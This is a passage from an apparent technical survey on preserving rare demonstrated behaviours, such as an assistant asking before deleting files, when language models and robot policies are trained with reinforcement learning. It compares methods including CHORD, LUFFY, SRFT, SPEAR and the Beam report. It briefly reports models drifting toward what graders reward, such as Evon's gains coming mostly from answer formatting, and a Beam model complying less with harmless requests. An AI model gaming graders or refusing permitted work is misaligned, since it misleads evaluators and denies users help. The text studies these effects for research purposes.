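Here π_ref is the model before reinforcement learning, β is the strength of a reverse-KL penalty, and γ is the strength of plain cloning on text from the pretraining data. The cloning term greatly reduced the losses, and people did not like the responses any less. Strengthening the KL penalty instead lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores on two reading tests.

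The model was already trained on the pretraining text, but demonstrations today often come from a stronger model, which may write very differently. Its responses are used because they are easy to collect and a program can discard those with wrong answers. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths responses from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. R1's responses averaged 6,132 tokens, while Qwen's averaged 659. A model trained with an imitation loss on such data learns R1's wordiness along with its methods.

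A demonstrator whose style is similar to the trained model's can work better than a stronger one. For a tool-use task, the researchers replaced demonstrations from R1 with ones from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a weaker model whose style was closer to that of the model being trained. Cloning followed by reinforcement learning then scored 77.7 instead of 76.1. The gain is small and comes from one task, but it suggests that developers should compare demonstrations with the model's own responses before choosing a source.

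### CHORD

CHORD, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed, trains on both losses at once:

L = (1 − μ) · L_GRPO + μ · L_SFT.

L_SFT is the plain cloning loss averaged over demonstrated tokens, which language-model researchers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Dividing the whole loss by 1 − μ gives the joint loss with λ = μ/(1 − μ). In the maths experiments, μ fell from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps and then stayed there, so λ fell from 9 to about 0.05, a reduction of about 170 times. Many schedules in robotics reach zero, but this one does not.

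When the researchers used cloning alone, accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems first fell as R1's style disrupted the model's own, then rose above its starting level as the model adapted, and finally slipped as the model overfitted. The schedule therefore lowers μ, which is meant to reduce the influence of the demonstrations before the overfitting begins.

For maths, the researchers used 5,000 demonstrations and 20,000 separate problems for reinforcement learning. For tool use, they trained LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct with 500 demonstrations and 5,000 tasks, and lowered μ over the first 30 of 100 steps. They also tested CHORD-φ, a version that keeps μ at 0.1 and gives each demonstrated token its own weight. Zhang and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

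In the table, AMC and AIME are mathematics competitions, and MMLU-Pro tests reasoning across many subjects. Scores are percentages.

| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| Best cloning run | 55.9 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 38.4 | 69.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| Best cloning run, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
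| CHORD with falling μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 77.6 |
| CHORD-φ | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

Both versions did better in the competitions than reinforcement learning alone. The tool-use gains were small. The falling schedule also lowered the MMLU-Pro score below that of reinforcement learning alone, so strong early imitation of maths responses may have reduced the model's ability in other subjects.

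Without token weights, keeping μ fixed worked worse than lowering it. At 0.1 and 0.5, the model earned less reward, and at 0.02 it did not improve much on reinforcement learning alone. The researchers warn that a fixed μ might fail even to match reinforcement learning alone, because the model has to follow two conflicting styles throughout training. This is a drawback of keeping μ fixed, but the experiment measured reward, not whether any demonstrated behaviour survived.

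The researchers also tied μ to success by setting it to max(0, τ − average reward). With τ = 0.5, an average reward of 0.3 gives μ = 0.2, and any average above 0.5 removes the anchor. On tool use, the rule scored 78.1 with τ = 0.5 and 75.6 with τ = 0.7. It is unsuitable for protecting a behaviour that the reward ignores, because the protection ends once the average reward reaches τ, even if the model has stopped showing that behaviour.

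### What token weights protect

CHORD-φ multiplies the cloning loss of each demonstrated token by p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability under the current policy. The weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.1. At p = 0.001, when the model has almost stopped producing the token, the weight is about 0.001, compared with 1 in plain cloning.

Zhang and colleagues chose the weight p(1 − p) to keep training stable. When they mixed in demonstrations without token weights, the policy's entropy rose sharply, a sign that its established habits were breaking down. Weighting each token by its probability p alone made the policy overconfident, because the loss mostly reinforced tokens the policy already favoured. The weight p(1 − p) is small when p is near 0 or 1, so learning concentrates on tokens the policy is unsure about.

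These weights limit how much the demonstrations change the model's existing habits, but they don't protect the demonstrated behaviour from reinforcement learning. The token weight removes the strong pull towards improbable demonstrated actions that makes a data anchor useful for rare behaviour.

The one-state model shows how much protection this costs. Suppose a single token decides whether the assistant asks, a share d of the demonstrations ask, and asking earns Δ less than deleting. With the weight treated as a constant in each update, the total push on asking is proportional to

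p(1 − p) · [λ(d − p) − Δ].

The probability of asking settles at d − Δ/λ, or falls towards zero if this value is negative. With d = 2% and Δ = 0.2, the model keeps asking only if λ is above 10. Keeping half the demonstrated share requires a λ of 20, about 100 times what is needed with plain cloning. CHORD-φ sets μ = 0.1, which makes λ 0.11, so a reward gap of just over 0.002 is enough to eliminate asking.

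Response lengths give a rough measure of how much of R1's style each version kept. On maths, the model trained with a falling μ averaged 6,081 tokens, almost the same as R1. CHORD-φ averaged 2,444 and reinforcement learning alone 1,423. On tool use, R1 averaged 315 tokens, CHORD-φ 120 and reinforcement learning alone 118. Losing R1's wordiness was harmless there, since CHORD-φ had the best score. A useful habit to which the model assigned an equally low probability could have disappeared in the same way.

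Restoring the full cloning pull on every improbable token is risky when the demonstrations come from another model. The researchers tried a weight of (1 − p)^γ, which keeps nearly the full pull on improbable tokens and reduces it on the rest. Accuracy on AMC fell to 34.4%, compared with 55.0% for reinforcement learning alone in the same test. Many of the improbable tokens probably reflected R1's writing style.

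A token's current probability p can be low because the model never wrote that way or because reinforcement learning has suppressed the token, and p alone doesn't show which. A developer could instead calculate the weight from a frozen copy of the cloned model. If that copy gave "Should" a probability of 0.3, the weight would stay at 0.21 however improbable the word became under the current policy. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Another option is to rewrite the demonstrations in the model's own style, so that plain cloning introduces fewer unfamiliar tokens.

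### Demonstrations inside the reinforcement-learning group

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, which learns from demonstrations through the reinforcement learning loss, without a separate imitation loss. The model made seven attempts at each maths problem, one correct response from R1 was added, and advantages were calculated across all eight. If all the model's attempts fail, the average reward is 0.125, so R1's response has an advantage of 0.875. If four attempts succeed, its advantage falls to 0.375, and if all seven succeed, it falls to zero. The model therefore imitates R1 less on each problem as it learns to solve that problem.

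This helps when the model can't find a good response by itself. On a set of hard problems, LLaMA-3.1-8B's reward fell to zero with ordinary reinforcement learning but kept rising with LUFFY. However, the demonstration's reward also has to be high enough relative to the rewards of the model's own attempts. Suppose the file assistant deletes at once in all seven attempts and earns 1 each time, while the demonstration asks first and earns 0.8. The demonstration then has an advantage of −0.175, so the method would train the model not to copy it.

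Improbable tokens were also a problem for LUFFY. The researchers first weighted each demonstrated token by p, and training quickly reinforced the parts of R1's responses that were already likely under the model. Performance rose fast, then levelled off at about that of ordinary reinforcement learning. They therefore replaced p in the objective with p/(p + 0.1), which changes the weight on the cloning gradient to 0.1p/(p + 0.1)². *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, omits the factor p from this weight, which makes it a thousand times too large at p = 0.001.

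The table shows how strongly each loss pulls on a demonstrated token, relative to plain cloning, which is 1 throughout. The LUFFY figures assume an advantage of 1. The last column gives the pull of the cloning term in SRFT (Fu and colleagues) when the policy's entropy is 0.5.

| Probability of the token | Weight p | CHORD-φ | LUFFY | SRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
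| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0098 | 0.30 |

LUFFY pulls about ten times as hard as CHORD-φ on a nearly abandoned token, but still only 1% as hard as plain cloning.

Yan and colleagues compared LUFFY with other ways of using the same R1 responses to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The maths score averages six tests, and the other score averages three tests of science and general knowledge.

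| Training | Maths | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Cloning alone | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning plus a cloning loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Adding a plain cloning loss gave the worst maths result and took more computing time, because the model learned to write very long responses. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with less data, LUFFY did much better than reinforcement learning alone on AIME 2025 but scored almost the same on AMC.

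SRFT combines the two approaches. It puts R1's responses into the reinforcement-learning group and also clones them with a weight of 0.5 · exp(−H), where H is the policy's entropy. The weight falls from 0.5 when the policy is certain (H = 0) to 0.18 when H = 1. Fu and colleagues wanted imitation to have less influence while the model was uncertain, whereas SAGE, described earlier, gives it more influence in that case.

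SRFT's rule at least changes the weight in the right direction for preserving behaviour. If the file assistant asks before half of its deletions, the entropy of that choice is 0.69 and the weight is 0.25. If it asks before only 1%, the weight rises to 0.47. In practice, the program measures entropy over many tokens, so losing one behaviour would hardly change it. More importantly, SRFT gives every token in a demonstration the same weight, however improbable the token has become.

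SRFT averaged 59.1 on five maths tests, compared with 55.5 for LUFFY and 49.3 for reinforcement learning alone. When the researchers fixed the cloning weight at 1, the average fell to 55.1, which they attribute to no longer adjusting the weight by entropy. But the entropy rule never gives a weight above 0.5, so the fixed version also gave imitation at least twice the weight. A fixed weight of 0.3 would have been a fairer comparison.

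The fixed version still beat reinforcement learning alone, which conflicts with the poor results Yan and Zhang reported for fixed cloning. The starting model can't explain the conflict with Yan's result, because Fu and colleagues used the same model and took training data from the same collection. The extra terms in SRFT or the balance between the losses may explain it. A developer should therefore test a small fixed anchor before ruling it out.

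### Learning from the model's own successes

A developer without outside demonstrations can store the model's own successful attempts and train on them again, which is called self-imitation. Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, used it to train language-model agents that take many steps before receiving a reward. Their method, SPEAR, saves attempts with positive advantages. Later it recalculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the median of recent average rewards from its reward, and drops attempts that no longer beat the median. An attempt that earned 1 when the average was 0.2 starts with an advantage of 0.8, which falls to 0.3 once the median reaches 0.7.

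SPEAR increases the weight on imitation during training, whereas CHORD decreases it. SPEAR imitates the agent's own successes, which are few and often clumsy early on, and when the researchers replayed them at full strength from the start, the agent stopped exploring. CHORD imitates R1's responses, which are good from the first step, so there is less reason to delay imitation.

Self-imitation raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 72.8% to 77.3% on text-based household tasks and from 56.8% to 74.2% on simulated online shopping. With a 32-billion-parameter model that could run code, it raised the AIME 2025 score from 54.0% to 56.9% but lowered the AIME 2024 score from 64.7% to 63.8%.

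The model wrote the stored attempts itself, so they don't introduce an unfamiliar style. They can also help preserve a rare method that solves problems other methods can't, because one success provides several updates. They can't protect a behaviour that the reward undervalues. Suppose the model asks before deleting in one of eight attempts and receives a reward of 0.8, while the other seven attempts receive 1. The attempt that asks has a negative advantage and is never stored, but those that delete without asking are, so self-imitation would speed up the loss of asking. The store also holds only attempts from recent versions of the policy, so it can't bring back a behaviour that disappeared long ago.

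In the same experiments, a useful behaviour disappeared. When the reward covered only correct answers, the agent's early code often failed because of missing imports or undefined variables, and it soon stopped writing code and reasoned in text alone. A constant reward for using tools fixed this but eventually led to so many calls that the agent ran out of room to answer. The researchers therefore rewarded tool use early and reduced that reward over time. This works for a behaviour that needs practice before it increases the main reward, which can then maintain it.

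### Why reinforcement learning may need less protection than cloning

Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They used GRPO without a KL penalty and compared it with supervised fine-tuning across dozens of settings. They measured forgetting by testing the language model on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, programming and instruction following, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement learning left the scores on these tests almost unchanged.

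The source of the training data affected forgetting more than penalties for wrong answers did. Training only on the model's own correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO did. A method that penalised wrong answers but took all its examples from other models caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

The forward KL from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits, and 71% in the language-model experiments. When the researchers chose the training labels that solved the digit task with the least possible KL, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Cloning therefore causes forgetting when the demonstrations are far from what the model would have written, as R1's responses were, but is not harmful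 in itself. The low scores on other subjects after cloning in the LUFFY experiments fit this explanation.

Chen, Razin and colleagues also found, in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting on other tasks, and they traced this to on-policy data. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic.

Neither study measured whether rare behaviours survived on the prompts that earned the reward. Shenfeld and colleagues' theory predicts that some will disappear. They prove that, under certain conditions and with rewards of 0 or 1, training ends at the policy closest to the original among those that always earn the reward. Suppose the original assistant deletes at once 78% of the time, asks 2% of the time and fails 20% of the time, and that deleting earns 1 and failing earns 0. If asking also earns 1, the final policy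 deletes 97.5% of the time and asks 2.5% of the time. If asking earns 0, the final policy never asks, even though it is the closest policy to the original that always earns the reward.

The prediction for equally rewarded behaviours is also optimistic, because the proof is for training that fully fits the reweighted outputs at each round. Ordinary gradient steps can still displace a rare behaviour, as in the earlier tutoring example.

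Given these findings, a strong cloning loss on another model's responses could damage skills the model would otherwise keep. This is a further reason to apply the loss only to the behaviours at risk and to use demonstrations close to the model's own style.

### Beam and rewarding the behaviour directly

Developers can also preserve a behaviour by including tasks that reward it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach in a production model with 501 billion parameters. The company trained one teacher model for coding and other agent tasks and another for safety, accuracy and helpfulness. It then used distillation to train a single model to match both teachers.

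Safety examples made up 1.6% of the alignment teacher's demonstrations and 0.2% of the demonstration tokens. During the teacher's reinforcement learning, safety tasks made up a fixed 5% of the mixture. A judge model rewarded the teacher for refusing or redirecting harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The teacher learned from its own responses and could earn reward in ways the demonstrations never showed, so this was not an imitation loss.

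Reinforcement learning raised the model's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%, both as relative changes from the model after supervised fine-tuning. Distillation then lowered refusal by 4.4% and raised compliance by 9.9%. The released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. If each change is relative to the stage before, compliance was about 83% after supervised fine-tuning and 74% after reinforcement learning.

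The choice of tasks may have contributed to the fall. The mixture contained five harmful requests for every harmless one, and Reflection AI removed tasks that the model already handled reliably. Removing them saves computation but also removes the reward that would have maintained those behaviours. The company did not test other proportions in the same model, so the cause is uncertain. A developer who protects one behaviour this way should also include tasks that reward the opposite behaviour when it is correct.

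Rewarding a behaviour works only if the model sometimes produces it. Reflection AI wanted Beam to decline factual questions it couldn't answer, which it rarely did. The company first added demonstrations from an earlier Beam model, two-thirds of which declined to answer. In reinforcement learning, a correct answer received a reward of 1, declining received 0.5 and a wrong answer received 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than declining only when the model had more than a 50% chance of being right. The company chose questions on which the model's attempts received different rewards, since GRPO provides no training signal when all attempts receive the same reward. These tasks made up about 3% of the mixture. Wrong answers became less common, while accuracy on familiar questions stayed roughly the same.

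The company also developed a way to predict which behaviours would grow. If a behaviour appears in a share π of responses and L is its log-odds, then

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π).

Here g is how much more reward the behaviour earns than the alternatives, measured in standard deviations within a group of responses, and κη is a constant fitted on one earlier run. Behaviours become more common when g is positive, become rarer when it is negative, and stay at the level set by supervised fine-tuning when it is near zero. Under this equation, demonstrations help a rare behaviour that earns a good reward, because raising its share from 2% to 20% before reinforcement learning makes its log-odds grow eight times as fast at the start.

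Reflection AI used the equation to predict whether unwanted habits, such as unnecessary formatting, would grow or shrink under different rewards, and the predictions matched what happened. A related equation predicted gains in reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. A developer could use the same method before training to find demonstrated behaviours with negative g, which need an anchor or a different reward. However, the company estimates π and g from a few dozen groups of responses, which is too few for very rare behaviours. With 30 groups of 16 responses, a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 responses has a 62% chance of not appearing. For such behaviours, the developer would have to use prompts that call for them, or start the model partway through demonstrations that contain them.

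## Testing whether rare behaviours survived

### Why overall scores miss the loss

A policy can lose a rare behaviour without its overall score falling. Suppose the file assistant needs to restore files from a backup in one run in 90. Losing that skill completely lowers its success rate by at most 1.1 percentage points, so a two-point improvement on ordinary runs would hide the loss. If the reward discourages a behaviour, such as asking before a deletion, losing that behaviour raises the score.

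*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes this in Evon, a language model for English and eight Indian languages. Reinforcement learning raised Evon's accuracy on 5,000 maths problems from 51.0% to 85.8%. On a reading test in Indian languages, Evon went from answering 8.7% of questions in English to 91.7%, because no part of the reward depended on the language of the answer. The maths score was also a poor guide to what the model had learned, since about 94% of the gain came from more often putting the final answer in the box that the grader checked.

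Accuracy can also stay flat when a model acquires a behaviour. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek. Before training, one base model wrote none of its 1,000 reasoning traces in Greek. After training, the released models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. Yet the best of 15 training runs scored 76.5% on a Greek test, compared with 77.2% for the base model. Because accuracy barely changed when the models learned to reason in Greek, measuring it is unlikely to show whether they later stop doing so.

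Single-attempt accuracy has a similar weakness when a problem has several solutions. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) found that GRPO crowded out correct but unlikely proofs of theorems. The trained model solved some problems in fewer attempts, but it did worse than the original model when both were given more attempts.

### A procedure for measuring survival

A developer can test for each behaviour separately:

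1. List the demonstrated behaviours, including those the reward ignores, with each one's share of the demonstrations and the states that call for it.
2. Write a detector for each behaviour, such as a program that checks whether the assistant asked a question before deleting.
3. Save states from held-out demonstrations just before the behaviour occurs. Add similar states where it would be wrong, so that a policy that always asks does not pass.
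4. Run the cloned policy and the trained policy from the same states with the same sampling settings.
5. Record how often each policy attempts the behaviour, how often its attempts succeed, and how likely it finds the held-out demonstrations.
6. Run both policies from the usual start to see how often they reach those states.

The clone needs testing too. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) shows that strengthening some common forms of regularisation can remove demonstrated alternatives during cloning. Without results for the clone, a developer might blame reinforcement learning for a loss that happened during cloning.

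The simplest test compares the behaviour's share of the trained policy's episodes with its share of the demonstrations. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) made this comparison for cloned policies, for example by counting left and right turns at a junction. Many robotics papers instead report entropy, scaled so that 0 means the policy always behaves the same way and 1 means it uses every behaviour equally often. *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (2024) points out that this can mislead. A robot that always goes left from one starting state and right from another has an entropy of 1, although it has only one behaviour in each state. The paper therefore also measures entropy separately for each starting state.

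High entropy also doesn't show that a policy preserved the demonstrated behaviour, because entropy is highest when the policy chooses every option equally often. If demonstrators asked before 2% of deletions, a policy that asks before half of them has the maximum entropy but asks 25 times as often as they did.

Measuring the success rate among attempts helps separate losing a skill from no longer choosing to use it. Suppose the clone tries to restore files in 90 of 100 saved cases and succeeds in 80. If the trained policy tries in 85 cases and succeeds in 20, it has become worse at restoring files. If it tries in five and succeeds in four, it has mostly stopped trying. A policy may also attempt a behaviour only in easy cases. Accuracy roughly doubled among the answers Evon still gave in the requested script, but the model had chosen which questions to answer that way, so the rise does not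 prove that it had improved.

Measuring the **likelihood of held-out demonstrations** can detect a decline that sampling misses. If a behaviour's probability falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million, it will probably be absent from a few hundred episodes both before and after, but its loss, −log π, rises from 9.2 to 13.8. *F-GRPO* (2026) measures this loss on correct solutions that had low probability under a language model before reinforcement learning. The loss rose least when GRPO sampled two responses per question, most with eight, and an intermediate amount with 32. With eight responses, reweighting the updates made the rise smaller.

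Developers should calculate this loss on the actions or tokens where the behaviour begins, because an average over a whole response can hide the change. They should also read some outputs, because the loss can rise when only the wording has changed, for example from "Should I delete these?" to "Do you want me to delete these?" A low loss doesn't guarantee that the behaviour works either. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends running full tasks as well, because small errors can accumulate.

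A detector with a low error rate can still be too inaccurate to measure a rare behaviour. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1% of episodes, and its detector recognises 95% of real cases but also flags 2% of the other episodes. The measured rate is 2.9% while the behaviour exists and 2.0% after it has disappeared, so a complete loss looks like a fall of about a third. Developers should check the detector by hand on outputs from the trained policy as well as on demonstrations, since training may have changed the behaviour's form. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe six failures in their own measurements, each of which led them to a false conclusion until a control exposed the error.

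### How many episodes and training runs to use

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of episodes, the chance of missing it in n independent episodes is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. Estimating a change in its rate takes many more episodes. The last column of the table shows how many episodes each policy needs for an 80% chance of detecting that the rate has halved, at the 5% significance level.

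| Starting rate | Episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Episodes per policy to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 16 |
| 10% | 29 | 435 |
| 1% | 299 | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 47,000 |

Starting from saved states can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. If the assistant restores files after 90% of failed moves, and one run in 90 contains a failed move, it restores files in 1% of all runs. Detecting a halving in how often it restores files takes about 4,700 ordinary runs per policy, or about 16 if each run starts from a different failed move. The starts have to vary because running the policy 100 times from one saved state reveals little about its behaviour in other states.

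Seeing no cases in 299 episodes is good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but it doesn't show that the behaviour has gone. A behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of episodes would be absent from a sample of 299 episodes 74% of the time.

More episodes make the estimate for one trained policy more precise, but they don't show how much the result would vary if the developer trained again. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same configuration three times and changed only the random seed, it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or training recipe that they had measured. For a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two methods, they calculate that each method needs about

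n = 2 · (3.24 · σ/Δ)²

training runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With their σ of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 runs per method, and 3.2 points takes 40. With three runs per method, a common number in robotics papers, the difference would have to be about 12 points.

Behaviours can vary less between runs than scores do. In all three of those runs, for example, the typical reasoning trace was entirely in Greek. A developer should therefore estimate σ separately for each behaviour before deciding how many runs to pay for.

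### Behavioral Mode Discovery

In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) counted which demonstrated behaviours simulated robots kept after reinforcement learning. For each of three arm tasks, they trained a diffusion policy on 1,000 demonstrations from a motion planner:

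- **Reach:** touch a ball by passing an obstacle on either side (two ways).
- **Lift:** stand a peg upright by gripping either end (two ways).
- **Avoid:** cross a table by any of 24 routes between obstacles.

Other tests used a four-legged robot that could walk to any of four goals, and a kitchen robot that had to complete three of four jobs in any order, which gives 24 possible sequences.

The researchers used PPO to fine-tune each policy in several ways. Full fine-tuning changed the diffusion policy itself, the residual method added small corrections to a frozen policy's actions, and the steering method chose the random noise from which a frozen policy generates its actions. They ran each method with three random seeds and tested the resulting policies on 1,024 episodes.

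Along with overall success, they reported three measures. One was success averaged equally over the behaviours. Another was coverage, the number of behaviours with a success rate of at least 80%. The third was the entropy of the policy's choices, scaled from 0 to 1. These are the results for Avoid:

| Policy | Overall success | Routes solved, out of 24 | Success averaged over routes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
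| Before reinforcement learning | 94% | 20 | 86% | 0.63 |
| Residual | 98% | 1 | 4% | 0.00 |
| Steering | 100% | 2 | 9% | 0.01 |
| Full, two denoising steps | 100% | 6.3 | 26% | 0.13 |
| Full, last ten denoising steps | 100% | 1 | 4% | 0.00 |
| Residual with regulariser | 99% | 7.3 | 30% | 0.53 |
| Steering with regulariser | 100% | 10 | 42% | 0.58 |
| Full, two steps, with regulariser | 94% | 9.7 | 43% | 0.57 |

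Ordinary fine-tuning raised success to between 98% and 100% but eliminated most of the routes. The researchers think shorter routes earned more reward. If the reward came only at the end, their discount factor of 0.99 would make a route 20 steps longer worth 18% less.

Coverage counts every route equally, however rarely the policy takes it, while entropy depends on how evenly the policy uses the routes. With two routes left, an entropy of 0.01 means the steered policy took the second one in only about 0.5% of episodes. In Lift, the steered policy had an entropy of 0.98 because it used both grips about equally often, but it succeeded only 78% of the time. Anyone looking at just one of the two measures would have missed one of these problems.

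Among the other tasks, every method kept both ways of passing the obstacle in Reach. In a simpler navigation test with four goals, the researchers moved the rewarded locations away from those in the demonstrations. After full fine-tuning with two denoising steps, the policy could reach an average of 2.3 goals when the locations were rotated by 22.5 degrees, and 1.7 at 45 degrees. This suggests that more behaviours disappear as the reward moves further from what the demonstrators did.

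The regulariser works by giving the policy a code z, drawn at random at the start of each episode. A second network q tries to identify the code from the states the robot visits, and the policy earns an extra reward of

λ · [log q(z|s) − log p(z)],

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that code. With eight equally likely codes, the term in brackets is 0 if the network can only guess and 2.08 if it is certain of the right code. The policy therefore earns more if each code leads to a recognisably different behaviour. The researchers first trained with this reward alone, so that the policy would find several behaviours before the task reward could favour one.

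The regulariser usually helped. The steered four-legged robot reached 3.7 goals on average with the regulariser and one without it. Replacing the regulariser with a bonus for random actions or for novelty also left the robot reaching one goal. In the kitchen, the regulariser raised the number of job sequences from one to 2.3, but the success rate fell from 99% to 82%. In Lift, full fine-tuning lost one of the two grips even with the regulariser.

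This regulariser's reward never compares the policy with the demonstrations, so it is not an imitation loss. Two routes that no demonstrator took could earn as much reward as two demonstrated ones, and a behaviour shown 2% of the time could become as common as any other. The researchers also did not report how often each route appeared in the demonstrations, so the results do not show whether rare routes disappeared first. The study is strong evidence of the problem, but it does not test weighted imitation as a solution.

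### Direct tests of weighted imitation

No published experiment appears to combine online reinforcement learning, advantage-weighted imitation and separate counts of rare demonstrated behaviours, though several studies have some of these elements. The tests on Sokoban in NetHack measured a rare skill during reinforcement learning, but their anchor did not use advantage weights. LAPO used advantage weights and measured a rare route, but it trained only on stored data, and the rare route earned the highest reward.

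Tang, He and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled test of the weights themselves in *AWLS*. They trained robots on stored demonstrations, froze the resulting policy, and used advantage-weighted imitation to adjust its noise input. Success averaged 62.2% on four simulated hand tasks. Uniform weights lowered it by 6.3 points, shuffling the advantages among the actions lowered it by 6.9, and keeping only the better half of the actions lowered it by 2.0. The gain therefore came from the critic's ranking of the actions, not from extra training or uneven weights.

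In another test, Tang and colleagues mixed expert demonstrations with noisy versions of them. The critic gave expert actions about 2.3 times as much weight as noisy ones, and the policy moved towards the expert behaviour, whereas plain cloning reproduced both. Favouring the expert behaviour was correct here because the noisy behaviour was worse, so the test does not cover useful behaviours that the critic undervalues.

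The evidence on resampling is better, but it covers only cloning. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* trained a simulated arm to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. When one position had nine demonstrations and the others had 27 each, success at that position was significantly lower than with 21 demonstrations of each. Sampling the nine demonstrations more often restored performance for two of the positions. It did not for blocks on the right, where a switch often got in the way, probably because the policy overfitted to the repeated examples. This harder behaviour needed varied demonstrations, which resampling could not provide.

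Another method in the same study automatically gave more weight to behaviours that were hard for the policy to imitate. This helped when all the demonstrations were good. When a third of them were poor, the method gave the poor ones more weight and lowered success, so a behaviour with high imitation loss is not necessarily worth protecting.

### A comparison that would isolate the effect

A decisive experiment would start every training run from the same clone and compare five methods:

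| Method | Demonstration loss | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | None | How much behaviour disappears without an anchor |
| Uniform cloning | Equal weights | Whether any data anchor helps |
| Shuffled advantages | Advantage weights assigned to random actions | Whether uneven weights alone have an effect |
| Advantage weights | Normalised exp(A/β) | Whether the critic's ranking helps |
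| Resampling by behaviour | Equal weights, with rare behaviours drawn more often | Whether protection needs labels for each behaviour |

The dataset should contain rare behaviours whose shares and rewards the researchers control. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) controlled the shares by creating deliberately uneven versions of two datasets, including Avoid, whose original human demonstrations contained four examples of each route. A test could include three behaviours that each make up 2% of the demonstrations, with one earning more than the common alternative, one earning the same and one earning less. The one-state model predicts that advantage weights will help the first, make no difference to the second and harm the third.

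Every method should get the same rare examples. *MOSS* (2026) used a similar control when it tested cloning on datasets with 10 demonstrations of one behaviour and 90 of another. It compared policies trained on all 100 demonstrations with a policy trained on only the 10 rare ones, and tested only the rare behaviour. The comparison showed whether the common demonstrations helped or hindered learning the rare behaviour.

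The researchers should also apply the weights the same way in every method they compare. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning clothes-folding robot, samples high-advantage frames more often instead of multiplying their loss. The two approaches give the same average update, but sampling saves computation because it almost never loads low-weight frames. If one method used sampling and another used loss weights, part of any difference between them could come from noise or the amount of computation.

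The researchers should save policies throughout training and compare survival at the same average reward. Comparing only the final policies would be misleading, because a method that has learned little may preserve more just by having changed less. They should also compare the methods after equal computation, including the computation used to process demonstrations. Each method should get the same number of attempts at tuning λ, using behaviours left out of the final test.

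Small effects will still take many tests to detect. In the earlier calculation with λ = 0.1, the policy asked 0.67% of the time under uniform cloning and 0.09% under advantage weights. Distinguishing these rates would take about 1,800 starts from deletion states per policy. If survival rates varied by 10 percentage points between training runs, detecting a 15-point difference between methods would take about 10 runs of each.

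Another control would replace the reward with random numbers, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos did. If a behaviour disappears under both random and real rewards, the training updates themselves are probably eroding it. If it disappears only under the real reward, the reward is the more likely cause.

### Erased, suppressed or replaced

A model may still be able to perform a behaviour that no longer appears. The behaviour is suppressed if the model rarely chooses it but can perform it when given a suitable prompt, a saved state or a different noise input. It is harder to show that the behaviour has been erased. The best evidence is that none of these inputs produces it and that the model needs as many demonstrations to relearn it as a similar model that never had it.

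Prompting alone can wrongly suggest that a model has lost a behaviour. After Kirouane and Petrocheilos's models learned to reason in Greek, they followed an instruction to think in English less than half the time. But they still reasoned in English when the question was in English, so the ability had survived.

An unreleased version of Evon shows suppression after reinforcement learning. Training against a judge model lowered its scores by 24 to 38 points on tests that require a short answer copied from a passage. The correct answers still appeared about as often, but inside longer sentences. The researchers then applied a policy anchor, training the model on its own responses to match an earlier version's token probabilities, with forward and reverse KL weighted equally.

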